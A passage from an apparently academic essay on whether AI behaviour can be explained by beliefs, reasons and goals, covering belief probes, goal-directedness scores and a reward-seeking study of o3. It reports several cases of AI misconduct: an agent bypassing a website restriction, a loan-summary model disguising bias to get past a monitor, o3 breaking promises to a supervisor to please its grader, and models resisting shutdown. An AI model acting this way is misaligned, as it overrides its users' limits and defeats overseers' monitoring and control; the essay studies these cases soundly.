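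Peters's contrast also fits some machines better than others. The programs it covers are separate from the models they explain. But a language model takes in the text it has already written, so a reason it gives early in a conversation could influence what it does later in it.

### The assumption that machines have no ulterior motives

Another reason Zerilli expects machines to be at least as predictable as people is that they are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". Unlike the corrupt parole officer, the network will always act on its beliefs about risk. Zerilli therefore thinks it is safe to infer a system's goal from the job it does.

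Zerilli was writing about networks trained to reproduce known answers, and the assumption is plausible for a system that only assigns risk scores. It is much less safe for language-model agents. Lindsey's 2026 update on interpretability research cites incidents in which AI systems tried to cover up prohibited actions. When an agent does something like this, we can no longer reliably infer its goal from the task its user gave it.

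This makes goals more informative, because two agents with the same task and information might act differently if one is also trying to avoid detection. But it also makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, since an explanation based on the assigned task could predict an agent's ordinary behaviour well and fail in the situations where people most need it.

### From successful explanation to agency

According to List, an intentional explanation presupposes that the system had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals, and chose one on that basis. Political scientists make these assumptions when they explain votes. They assume that voters have a choice between parties, compare them according to their preferences, and choose accordingly.

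The software agent could have bypassed the website's restriction, asked its user for a token or reported that it couldn't get the figures. An intentional explanation might be that it chose the bypass because it ranked finishing on time above respecting the restriction. This also explains why it didn't ask for a token instead. List regards this as an advantage, because people who ask why something happened usually want a contrastive explanation, and an intentional one already includes the alternatives.

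This is an advantage, but other explanations can have it too. The applicant's debts explain why the bank refused her and not her colleague, without assuming that the credit formula had options. An intentional explanation adds the claim that the system itself compared the alternatives, and this may be false.

List also disagrees with Dennett about what the success of such explanations shows. For Dennett, anything predictable from the intentional stance is thereby an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, and treats successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Physicists likewise treat gravity's explanatory success as evidence that it exists, without taking gravity to consist in that success.

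List argues that if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than anything else does, we have good evidence that it is one. According to List, some AI systems are so complex that explanations in terms of their algorithms do not capture what they can do, while explanations in terms of beliefs and goals do, so we have good reason to regard those systems as agents. If they also have alternatives to choose from, and their beliefs and goals make the difference to what they do, List is prepared to say that they have free will. List does not think this would make them conscious or morally responsible.

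An explanation in terms of agency must be clearly better than the alternatives, and for the chess computer it isn't. A rule that assigns a next move to every position on the board describes the computer just as well, without mentioning choice. List concludes that treating the computer as a choice-making agent is unnecessary, and that crediting it with free will would be over-interpretation. But List notes that one could reply that we may not have eliminated the goal if the only practical way to state the rule is to say that the computer makes whichever move scores highest on its objective.

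The parole network would probably fail the test too, since it only assigns a score to each set of inputs. Zerilli asks only whether the intentional stance is useful, and so can still apply it to the network. The two arguments therefore support different conclusions about different systems, and someone could accept Zerilli's argument without believing that any current model is an agent.

The weakest part of List's argument is the appeal to complexity. List suggests that we may be justified in treating a system as an agent if it is too complex for other explanations to be practical. But what is practical depends on our tools. If researchers found a readable algorithm inside the software agent next year, we would lose one reason for calling it an agent, even though the system itself had not changed. List can answer that goals might still give the better explanation, just as we would still explain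 people by their goals even if we understood their neurons. This is a good answer, but List would need to show that goals explain something the algorithm does not, and pointing to the system's complexity is not enough to show that.

List also concludes that if people understand systems best through beliefs and goals, the demand for explainable AI is a reason to build systems that have stable beliefs and goals and whose actions vary systematically with them. Some AI planning programs already represent goals explicitly. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly think their results support driving systems built around explicit goals. In such a system, an engineer could look up the car's goal when it braked instead of inferring it from the car's behaviour.

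This would make intentional explanations more reliable, but it would also make the machines more like agents, which their owners may not want for other reasons. A bank that only needs credit scores can avoid the choice by using the formula.

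## Whether models have the beliefs and reasons such explanations cite

An engineer might say that the software agent bypassed the restriction because it believed that getting a token would take too long. However well this explanation fits the incident, it is wrong if the agent had no such belief. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and therefore about what the engineer would have to find out to know whether the explanation is true.

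### Two views of belief

Dennett's view is a version of interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman's recent formulation, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

An interpretationist cannot establish the agent's belief from the bypass alone, because a single action fits many combinations of belief and desire. The agent might instead have believed that its user would refuse to give it a token. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer would need to know what the agent does in other circumstances. The original explanation looks better if the agent asks for a token whenever it is told in its instructions to expect a quick reply, and bypasses the restriction whenever it is told to expect a delay.

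On the other view, a belief is an internal state that represents some fact and guides what the system does. The agent's behaviour is then only evidence of a belief. The engineer would have to find a state that represents the delay, and show that it was active during the incident and contributed to the bypass.

Suppose a simple program looks up its responses in a gigantic table that lists the agent's response to every possible situation. The program behaves exactly as the agent does, so an interpretationist has to credit it with the same beliefs. On the other view it probably has none, because it contains no state that represents the delay and guides its responses in different situations. Nobody could build such a table, but the case shows that the two views differ on what a belief is, not just on how to detect one.

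### Predicting a model's answers from one belief

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the first view. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts about the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

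If a model acts on a belief, its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They allowed only simple rules for getting from the number to an answer, because with complicated enough rules a single number could encode any behaviour. Causal abstraction has the same problem when the mappings are unrestricted.

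One of their rules covers decisions with a stated threshold, such as "order a test if the chance of disease is above one in three":

Log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of the belief − log odds of the threshold)

α is the model's general tendency to act, and β is how sharply it responds to the threshold. Suppose α is 0 and β is 2. A degree of belief of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, three times the threshold's odds of 0.5. The odds that the model orders the test are then 3² to 1, a probability of 90%. A degree of belief of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, half the threshold's, so the model orders the test 20% of the time.

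A rational agent would treat this threshold just like an instruction that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or like a bet that pays two to one. A model that puts the chance of disease at 60% but refuses the bet seems not to have a settled belief. Smolin and Wilder found far fewer such mismatches in the most capable models. Their predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in highly capable models' answers. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even in a domain or with a type of instruction not used to fit the rules. Weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly reports that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

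An interpretationist can therefore say that a capable model ordered a test because it thought disease was likely. But the experiment covers only yes-or-no questions, and the models were either told what to aim for or asked to make a decision whose goal was obvious. Explaining the software agent's bypass is harder because nobody knows its goals independently.

### What an internal belief has to do

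Some researchers deny that a language model could have beliefs, because it only predicts which words come next. Levinstein and Herrmann reject this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They think it confuses what a system is trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive. Tracking which sentences are true might likewise help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from word prediction, along with the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

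This reply shows that models could have beliefs, but not that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the question is largely empirical. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should know the truth.
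- Coherence: it respects logic and does not depend on wording. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a practical demand, because a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers would struggle to measure.

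Some researchers look inside the model because they consider its behaviour weak evidence. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens. A language model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change every number inside the model. The objection to behavioural evidence has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because agents now carry out long tasks through software and Smolin and Wilder found orderly behaviour even in simple decisions.

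Early attempts to find beliefs inside models did badly. Researchers trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did this well for sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably detected a property that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

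Another method, by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to assign a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, without anyone labelling the sentences as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, and got accuracies of 50% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In the model's last layer, one probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and those with one an average of 0.035. The two averages add up to almost exactly 1, but the probe had learned to detect negation rather than truth.

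Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief, because it may extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's, but the uncle does not believe the reversed forecasts, since he buys shares according to his original ones.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers make the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated only if the internal states that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described affected its behaviour in the way that belief would.

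### From concepts to propositions

Many of the features that researchers find inside models stand for concepts, such as Texas or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety researchers need to know more than which concepts are active. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

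Besides the whole proposition, we need to know the model's relation to it, which Chalmers calls a propositional attitude. These attitudes include belief, desire and degree of confidence. If a lending model represents members of some group as often being denied loans, a bank would need to know whether the model believes that this happens or has it as a goal.

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term aim, which means building a system that records another system's most important attitudes over time. A log for the software agent might contain the goal of delivering the figures by noon, a judgment with 90% confidence that asking for a token would take too long, and the goal of getting around the restriction. An ideal log would also record which attitudes led to which. Chalmers calls this reason logging, and explaining the bypass would require it, because the agent could have had all three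 attitudes without the judgment about the delay affecting its choice.

Some experiments provide partial evidence that models have beliefs. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found internal activity that corresponded to a black tile on a particular square. When they changed it to the activity for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, so it was using the information. An attempt to give a language model a false belief was less convincing. After researchers edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", so what the researchers had changed did not meet the coherence standard.

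These methods test propositions that researchers chose beforehand, but a thought log would also have to include propositions they didn't expect. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers's paper, come closer to a log because they produce open-ended descriptions, though these are not always accurate.

Chalmers accepts that a system's behaviour can often be predicted better from a description of its algorithm than from its beliefs and goals, but objects that such a description does not explain why the system acted. This will not persuade someone who doubts that the system acted for reasons, since that person thinks there is no further "why" to explain once the algorithm has been described. The more familiar objections, that people may not be able to follow the algorithm and that describing it may miss generalisations, apply whether or not the system has reasons.

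Chalmers also offers a way to avoid the dispute over minds. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can call these states generalised attitudes without supposing that it has a mind. Beliefs in this sense are easier to attribute to models, but attributing them tells us less. Someone who hears that a bank's network "believed" an applicant was unreliable may expect it to reconsider when she produces new evidence, but having a generalised attitude doesn't imply that the network can do so.

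### Whether our words fit what a network represents

When Lucie asked what the number 13,483 had to do with her credit, she was asking what the neuron represented. Cappelen and Dever, who tell her story, approach this question with externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. The word "water" refers to H₂O because that is the liquid speakers have dealt with, even if they know no chemistry. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers can extend such theories to AI if they first remove the parts that apply only to humans.

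On this approach, SmartCredit's score of 550 could be about Lucie's creditworthiness because of how human assessors' scores shaped the network, even though the network works quite differently from an assessor. Lucie could then understand what the score is about without understanding the calculation. The approach would not determine what the 13,483 is about, because the training data tie only the final score to a human judgment. Chalmers allows that some of a system's propositions may have no equivalent in any human language, in which case researchers might need new notation to express them.

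Beliefs are also harder to find if externalism is true, meaning that what a state represents depends on the outside world. An engineer then cannot work out what a model's states represent from its weights and activity alone. Chalmers suggests either using facts about the environment as well, or settling for descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

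Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the text a model produces lacks even literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, we can't take a sentence the agent wrote about the delay as a statement of what it believed. But their conclusion is about outputs. A state inside the agent could still represent the delay, since representing something does not obviously require an intention to communicate it.

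### Prompts, habits and roles

Beliefs are harder to attribute to a model when they change with the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, they would need to know what the model believed and wanted. A model that contradicts what it wrote in another conversation may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed its belief. If an agent's instructions wrongly state that a website has lifted a restriction, the agent might describe bypassing it as permitted without intending to mislead.

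Chalmers suggests that when a model's answer depends on how someone asks, the model may be making different judgments at different times and have no stable belief. Philosophers say similar things about people who half-believe something. The model's judgment could still explain its output on that occasion, but would be a poor guide to what the model will do in the next conversation.

What looks like a strategy may also be a habit. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote summaries of loan applications, and a second copy of it used the summaries to decide on the applications. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or just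 acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

Under either explanation, the applicant's nationality counted against her, which is probably what she most wants to know. But the bank would have to establish which explanation is correct before telling a regulator that the model had tried to deceive the monitor.

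Role-play causes a similar problem. Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional scenario, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model then intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. An actor who plays a liar is not lying to the audience, but this comparison is less reassuring when the model is an agent, because actions it takes in character, such as deleting files, can have real effects.

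Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that AI researchers risk doing the same. Their warning is a good reason to keep "it wanted" or "it believed" out of an incident report when the only evidence is one striking transcript, but not when controlled comparisons have supported such wording.

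### Which agent has the belief

Even when there is good evidence for a belief, it may be unclear what holds that belief. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates: the underlying model, a single instance of it running on a particular text, and a character that the model is playing. They had models reason for a while, then made separate copies continue from the same point and compared the copies' beliefs. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so Smolin and Wilder conclude that distinguishing an instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model will sometimes be useful.

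If the software agent read on a web page that token requests take three days, only that conversation contains the information. Reading the page did not change the weights, so another copy of the model working for someone else does not have it. By contrast, the weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so every conversation can draw on it. And if a user asks the model to play a medieval doctor, it may blame an illness on an excess of bile, but this does not make it any worse at medicine in other conversations.

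The best candidate probably depends on who is asking. A user who wants to know why the agent bypassed the restriction needs to know what was in that conversation. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know whether the belief comes from the weights or from something retraining will not remove, such as a misleading web page.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

A belief can contribute to an action without giving the agent a motivating reason for it. For example, someone who believes they are being watched may stumble because the belief makes them nervous. A motivating reason must be something the agent took to favour the action, whereas a normative reason favours the action whether or not the agent noticed it.

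Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want AI systems to give reasons so that people can take responsibility for decisions. They hold that we should be able to hold someone responsible for a morally bad decision made with a system's help, which often requires a person to make the final decision. That person is responsible only if they know enough about what they are doing, so they need an explanation of the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues think an explanation that gives reasons is especially suitable, above all when the person disagrees with the system.

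In one example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last, and a manager, Herbert, has to decide whether to reject her. If Herbert sees only the ranking, he cannot tell whether it reflects April's experience or her race. He may also know something that the system does not, so its recommendation could be the best one given its own information and still be terrible given both its information and Herbert's.

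Herbert needs to know what influenced the ranking, in terms he can weigh against what he knows, but this does not require the system to have had reasons of its own. If he learns that April's short work history lowered her rank, he can decide whether it is a good reason to reject her, even if the system merely responded to a number. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a demand for explanations that people can use as reasons, which is weaker than a demand for explanations that report the system's motivating reasons.

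Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that post hoc methods are supposed to supply motivating reasons but supply normative ones at most. In their example, a bank refuses Steve a loan. LIME might cite his income, but that would describe LIME's own simple model, not what happened inside the bank's model. They propose justifying outputs instead of explaining them, much as an appeal court checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without asking about the judge's true motives. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it if its use is ethically justifiable.

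LIME may not provide even normative reasons. Showing that income has weight in a simple model does not show that a low income is a good reason to refuse Steve; that needs a separate argument. Justifying the hiring system also does not answer April's question. She could accept that the system does more good than harm overall and still want to know whether her race lowered her rank.

### Graff's dilemma

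Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks that reason-giving explanations are difficult or even impossible to get from automated decision systems. Graff defends a stronger claim against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main families of theories about what makes something an agent's reason, and Graff argues that neither fits black-box models or the methods used to explain them.

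According to causal and dispositional theories, an agent's reason for acting depends on states or dispositions that lead it to act. The agent must also have a normative attitude, meaning roughly that it takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could provide that attitude.

This is convincing for classifiers. Snow in the picture made the wolf classifier more likely to answer "wolf", but nothing in the classifier distinguished treating snow as evidence from just responding to it. A positive weight on snow does not amount to treating it as evidence. If it did, a kitchen scale would also have a reason for its reading, since more flour moves its needle. A person who relied on snow could stop after learning that it was irrelevant, but the classifier would keep responding to snow until someone retrained it.

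Graff's argument is mainly about models that classify, and language-model agents are a harder case. An agent can take in a new consideration and change its plan without retraining. Suppose the software agent asks for a token once it learns that the deadline has moved, still does so when the news is worded differently, and refuses to bypass the restriction, even under time pressure, if doing so would expose patients' records. Suppose also that researchers find the internal state that represents the deadline and can change the agent's choice by altering it. The agent would be doing much of what we expect of someone who treats a deadline as a reason. A sceptic could still say that it only imitates people who weigh reasons, but would have to explain what else weighing them requires. Experiments can therefore help to answer the question that this half of the dilemma raises about agents.

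Interpretative theories hold that giving someone's reasons means showing their decision in a positive light from their own perspective. Graff infers that the explainer must be able to answer further questions correctly, such as why a particular consideration mattered to the decision-maker, and must be able to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

Classifiers fail this test too. If someone asks why the wolf classifier relied on snow, the only answer is that its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. This explains where the mistake came from but doesn't make the classification look sensible from any point of view. For the credit network, the bank can explain why late payments matter, but the bank, not the network, is concerned about losing money.

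An agent's instructions often give it recognisable concerns. If we ask why finishing on time mattered, the answer may be that its user needed the figures for a meeting at noon, which makes some sense of the bypass from the agent's perspective. Experimenters could check this by giving the agent the same task with no meeting. But if the agent's concerns change with its prompt or role, the answer may hold for only one conversation. Training may also have given the agent concerns that its instructions do not mention, so an answer based on the instructions could be plausible but wrong.

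So Graff seems right about classifiers on both counts, but the question remains open for agents. Even if some agents have reasons, Graff's complaint about explanation methods still applies, because a list of influential inputs would not show that the agent took any of them to count in favour of its action. Graff warns that calling such lists "reasons" could create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on a model.

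### Reasons computed for neurons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), Hornischer and Leitgeb treat neurons as reasons for believing something (epistemic reasons) and use the network's activity to calculate how strongly each neuron supports a given proposition. They present this method as a first step towards what Chalmers proposed.

They begin with a set of sample inputs and record how active a neuron is for each. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. Suppose that a bank has four past applicants and that a neuron in its network responds to them as follows:

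| Applicant | Neuron's activity | e to the power of the activity | Late payments? | Over 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | No | No |

Now suppose we have picked one of the four at random. At first, each has a probability of 25%, so the odds that the person has late payments are 1 to 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb update these probabilities by multiplying each one by e to the power of the neuron's activity and then rescaling them so that they add up to 1. The odds of late payments become (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39 to 1. They define the strength of the reason as:

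Strength = ½ × natural logarithm of (updated odds ÷ original odds)

The neuron therefore supports "this applicant has late payments" with a strength of 1. For "this applicant is over 40", the updated odds are (7.39 + 1.00) ÷ (2.72 + 0.37), or about 2.72 to 1, which gives a strength of 0.5. One neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, so the method suits networks whose neurons respond to more than one thing. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add up the neurons' vectors.

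In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one neuron supported "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. The method was also used on a small language model that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The model's verdict reversed on 97.9% of the sentences it had correctly judged positive when the five positions in its last layer that most strongly supported a positive verdict were altered and the five that most strongly opposed one were set to their average values.

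These interventions matter because we can't tell from the vectors alone whether the network uses a neuron. A neuron with no outgoing connections could have the same vector as the one in the table and have no effect on anyone's score. The starting probabilities also come from the researchers, who usually treat all the samples as equally likely. The calculation therefore measures how much the neuron's activity should change the opinion of someone who starts from those probabilities, just as a smoke alarm gives us a reason to believe there is a fire.

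Motivating reasons are different because the agent must itself take them to count in favour of what it does. Hornischer and Leitgeb set aside reasons for action, so they do not address that dispute. Their method might help an engineer find a group of neurons in the software agent that supports "there is a deadline". The engineer would still have to show that the agent bypassed the restriction because of the deadline, and that it treated the deadline as a reason to do so.

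## How to test an explanation that cites goals

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so it is hard to show that the software agent bypassed the restriction because of its deadline. If the agent bypasses the restriction, we can say that it wanted to finish on time, and if it asks for a token and misses the deadline, we can say that it wanted to respect the website's rules. We can even credit a system with the goal of doing exactly what it did, but that explains nothing, because we could have made up a similar goal whatever the system had done.

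A fair test therefore needs a goal that somebody has stated in advance and a rival explanation that predicts something different.

### Comparing a goal with a habit

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. To describe it as a device, we give a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an agent, we give a goal and assume that the system usually takes the best available action for reaching it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat can be described either way, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". But the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its weights.

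Orseau and colleagues use Bayes's rule to decide which description a system's behaviour supports:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the behaviour given the goal ÷ its probability given the rival)

Suppose the software agent can get its figures in two ways, A and B, and A is faster. If its goal is to finish quickly, it will choose A with probability 0.9. If it only has a fixed habit, it will choose A with probability 0.6, whichever way is faster. In ten trials, it chooses A nine times. Each A multiplies the odds that it has the goal rather than the habit by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the one B multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Together, the ten trials multiply the odds by 1.5⁹ × 0.25, or about 9.6.

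If we thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the goal now has a probability of about 91%. But we might have had reasons to doubt the goal from the start. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving an explanation's initial weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the goal took five more bits to state than the habit, its odds would start at 1 to 32 and rise to about 0.3 to 1, so the habit would still be more likely.

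The result also depends on which habit we consider. A habit of choosing A 90% of the time would predict the ten trials exactly as well as the goal does, and more trials of the same kind would never separate the two unless we made B the faster way. The goal would then predict B with a probability of 0.9, and the habit would predict it with a probability of only 0.1. Nine B's in ten trials would favour the goal by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. Changing the circumstances so that the explanations predict different choices is therefore much more informative than watching the same choice again.

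Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices were rules that chose the triangle's next move from its last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles, and also when it turned each time it met a wall, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

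Two other cases show how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. The method gave a 92% probability that a randomly moving triangle was a device, even though neither description predicted its moves well. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classed as a device when the researchers assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but as an agent when they allowed its goal to change. Allowing this is reasonable because people change their minds, but an observer who allows enough changes can again fit a goal to any movement. The method limits this by giving each change of goal a low probability.

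### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score. They consider every level of skill with which a system might pursue a goal, find the level that best predicts what it does, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing:

Score = average log probability of the system's choices, given the goal − average log probability under random guessing

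In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The average for random guessing is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

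MacDermott and colleagues let researchers define goals by outcomes that exclude the system's own actions, to keep people from inventing a goal to fit any behaviour. If a mouse turned left, "it wanted to turn left" would fit, but "it wanted the cheese" might not. For the same reason, they think researchers would learn little from scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes. Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it, as they found when they enlarged the target area in a simulated world.

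The score compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, not with those of a habit. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turned right would get the full 0.69 even if it had no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting and fail in another. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit.

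*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals inside models, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers do have to choose which goals, rivals and outcomes to consider, but they don't control the result once they have chosen. For example, an engineer who predicts that the agent will switch to B when B becomes faster can be wrong.

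### What would change the choice

An agent acting on purpose can also cause effects it did not aim at. When the software agent bypasses the restriction, it gets the figures and puts extra load on the website's servers. Both effects are predictable, so a score based on prediction alone may not show which of them the agent intended.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines an outcome as intended, roughly, if the agent would have chosen differently had another option already secured that outcome. To test the software agent, an engineer could arrange for the figures to arrive by email. If the agent then leaves the restriction alone, it had bypassed the restriction to get the figures. The engineer could also put the same load on the servers in some other way. If the agent still bypasses the restriction, the load was only a side effect.

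Researchers can use intention-aware policy graphs to interpret records of a system's behaviour in terms of goals. They group the situations the system meets into a manageable number of states, then record what it does in each state and which state follows. They also list possible desires, such as delivering the figures. They use the records to calculate how likely the system is to fulfil each desire from each state, and they attribute an intention only where this probability is above a threshold.

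A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but lets researchers explain fewer moments. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of delivering the figures in 40 of 100 recorded moments, and a 60% chance in the other 60. With a threshold of 90%, the researchers can explain only 40 of the moments by an intention to deliver the figures, but the agent will deliver them 95% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, they can explain all 100, but the agent will deliver the figures only 74% of the time. A user who wants an answer about every action may prefer the lower threshold, while an accident investigator should probably prefer the higher one. Even a very high probability would not establish an intention, since a falling stone is certain to reach the ground but does not intend to.

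### Pleasing a grader or serving the developer

Researchers have tested the goals of much larger models by changing the models' circumstances. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model would behave the same way in either case.

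In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two goals by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, never how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

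The researchers had first tried documents about either the grader or users alone, but the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Documents that give the grader and users conflicting preferences rule out this explanation. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

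The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model's training rather than to the method, partly because the model it was built from already favoured the grader.

In the o3 versions, average preference for the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks grew during training, though the increase was clearer in some sets than in others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against invented EU laws, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

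The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
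|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

We can also use these rates to explain single outputs. With the reverse beliefs, the late version would have broken at most 9 promises in every 100 attempts instead of 87. So at least 78 of those 87 broken promises, or about 90%, depended on what the model believed about the two parties. For the early version, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16 out of 40. If someone asks why the late version broke a particular promise, "because it believed that the grader rewards finished tasks" is probably a good answer, although the model would have broken a few of the promises anyway.

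This is stronger evidence for a goal than most explanations of AI behaviour have, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The experiment also does not show why a model would seek its grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. A developer would want to know which it is, because a model that seeks approval only as a means may stop when approval no longer helps.

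### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

An explanation that cites a goal can also seem convincing because nobody has tested a simpler one. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some people took their resistance as a sign of a survival drive.

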